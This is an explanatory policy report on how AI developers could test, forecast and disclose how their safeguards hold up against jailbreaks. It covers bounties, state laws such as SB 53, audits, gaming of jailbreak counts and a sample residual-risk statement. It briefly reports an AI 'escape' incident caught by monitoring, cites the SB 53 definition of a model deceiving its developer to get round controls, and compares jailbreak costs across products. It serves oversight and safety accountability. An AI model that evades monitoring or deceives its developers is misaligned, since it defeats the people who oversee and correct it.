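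Few of the good reasons for keeping an attack secret justify hiding the fact that a test took place. The developer and tester could agree beforehand to publish a short result by a fixed date, stating the version tested, the hours spent, the bar for success and the number of jailbreaks found. The developer could then ask for technical details to be removed, but could not block publication. Without such an agreement, readers can't tell whether a safeguard passed its only test or failed four before passing a fifth.

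A standing bounty would also provide a record of how well safeguards hold up over time. Most of the bounties covered so far ran for a limited period, and their questions and rewards changed between rounds. If a developer kept the same questions and standard for success, and published the hours participants spent as well as their findings, outsiders could see whether each new version took longer to break. The developer would have to replace questions once their answers leaked, but it could run old and new ones side by side for a while.

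CNAS has proposed a permanent process in which government bodies would reproduce reported jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would also meet model providers every month to assess whether attackers or defenders were ahead. This would provide the neutral judge needed to score developers' forecasts. But officials would consider security when deciding what to disclose, so the public might see only part of the record.

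Outsiders can also make some forecasts. When OpenAI's researchers replaced private ChatGPT conversations with 100,000 from the public WildChat collection, the average error of their forecasts rose only from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An outside group could publish a rival forecast on release day, but only the developer could check which was closer, because outsiders can't measure the real traffic.

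### What the new rules require

Several state laws and one voluntary federal agreement now require large developers to report or submit to checks. The dates and duties under the state laws come from The Paypers (November 2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), and those under the federal agreement come from Reuters (December 2026).

| Rule | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
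| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Signed September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |

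The published frameworks describe what a company intends to do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, explains how the company assesses and reduces the catastrophic risks covered by the California law. A reader can use it to check whether a release followed the company's procedure, but not whether the safeguards worked.

Incident reports will add only some failures to the record. As enacted in 2025, SB 53 counts an incident as critical if a catastrophic risk has led to actual harm, or if stolen model weights or loss of control have caused death or injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A universal jailbreak that a researcher posts online, with no known victim, would not count. The reports go to the state, which publishes only anonymised summaries. Even complete reports would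 not show how many people tried to get past the safeguards, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

SB 53's ban on misleading statements may matter more for developers' claims about their safeguards. It forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that wrote "no universal jailbreak" while holding an unpublished report of one might have to defend that claim to the state's attorney general. Vague claims would be much harder to challenge, so the ban could also encourage developers to be vague.

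Reporting rules would be more useful if they required developers to say when each incident was detected, reviewed and stopped. OpenAI gave such times for the escape on 20 September 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's summary of its account, the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to look three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. A few dozen records like this would let outsiders estimate how quickly monitoring works for the incidents it catches.

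Audits could be the most useful way to check developers' claims, because an auditor can see unpublished tests, internal logs and the conversations that a monitor missed. An auditor could recalculate a recall figure or confirm that a null result came from the only test of its kind. Whether it does so will depend on its instructions, since it could also confirm that a company has a safety team and follows its own framework without testing a safeguard. The six companies in the accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, on 31 January 2027. OpenAI has backed two California bills that could help, SB 813 on independent safety assessments and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors.

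### Secrecy, precision and gaming

Publishing a working attack method plainly helps attackers, so a developer should keep it private at least until a repair is in place. A figure such as "six hours of expert work" reveals much less, but attackers can still use it to choose which product to attack first. FAR.AI's comparison, for example, priced a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 below one of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Delaying publication by a few weeks for repairs would reduce this risk while still leaving the figure on record. Secrecy also does harm, since customers and officials then rely on safeguards whose weaknesses only the developer and some attackers know.

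A range such as 1 to 10 per cent commits a developer to more than the word "low", which carries the same uncertainty but gives no indication of how large it is. A scoring rule that penalises wide ranges would discourage developers from answering "0 to 100". The worry about false precision is still well founded, because people drop the range when they repeat an estimate. The public remembered Anthropic's wide estimate of the effort in its first bounty as "3,000 hours", and a probability of harm would probably lose its range just as quickly.

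Gaming is harder to prevent. Once a company's reputation depends on a count of universal jailbreaks, it has an incentive to narrow the definition, restrict testers or train on the test questions. Changes in definition have already made Anthropic's claims from June and September 2026 hard to compare, whatever the motive. Scoring forecasts instead of safeguards removes part of the incentive, because a bad result doesn't lower the developer's score if the developer predicted it. A company could still pick easy forecasting questions, so someone else should write them. Outside testers would also need some test questions that the developer never sees.

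### A model residual-risk statement

This example uses an imaginary model and invented figures. Outside experts have found two universal jailbreaks in 2,000 hours of testing, a rate of one per 1,000 hours. The developer expects about 450 hours of similar outside testing in the 90 days after release, which gives a 36 per cent chance of at least one more discovery (1 − e^(−0.45)). Because this estimate is based on only two discoveries, its 80 per cent range is wide, from 11 to 70 per cent. Even at the top of that range, the chance of four or more discoveries in the 90 days would be about 3 per cent.

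| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version | Example Model 3.2 as sold on 1 March 2027, with all classifiers, monitoring and account bans switched on |
| Harm | A cyberattack that causes more than $100 million of damage and that the attacker could not have completed without this model |
| Attacker | A person or small group with less than $30,000 and no professional hacking experience, who may use jailbreaks found by others |
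| Bar for a universal jailbreak | One method that gets at least 75 per cent of a fixed, secret set of 72 cyber requests answered as well as the unguarded model would |
| Evidence | 2,000 hours of adaptive attacks on this version by two outside firms; two universal jailbreaks, both since blocked |
| Chance of another universal jailbreak | 36 per cent within 90 days (80 per cent range: 11 to 70), if outside experts test for about 450 hours |
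| Chance of the harm | 0.05 to 1 per cent within 12 months, from the estimates of 20 named experts |
| Weakest assumption | The number of people who will seriously attempt such an attack |
| What would prove it wrong | Four or more separate universal jailbreaks in those 450 hours; for the harm estimate, one such attack traced to this version would be strong evidence against it |
| Who decides | A named outside laboratory, which publishes the outcome on 30 May 2027 whatever it is, and reviews the harm estimate after 12 months |
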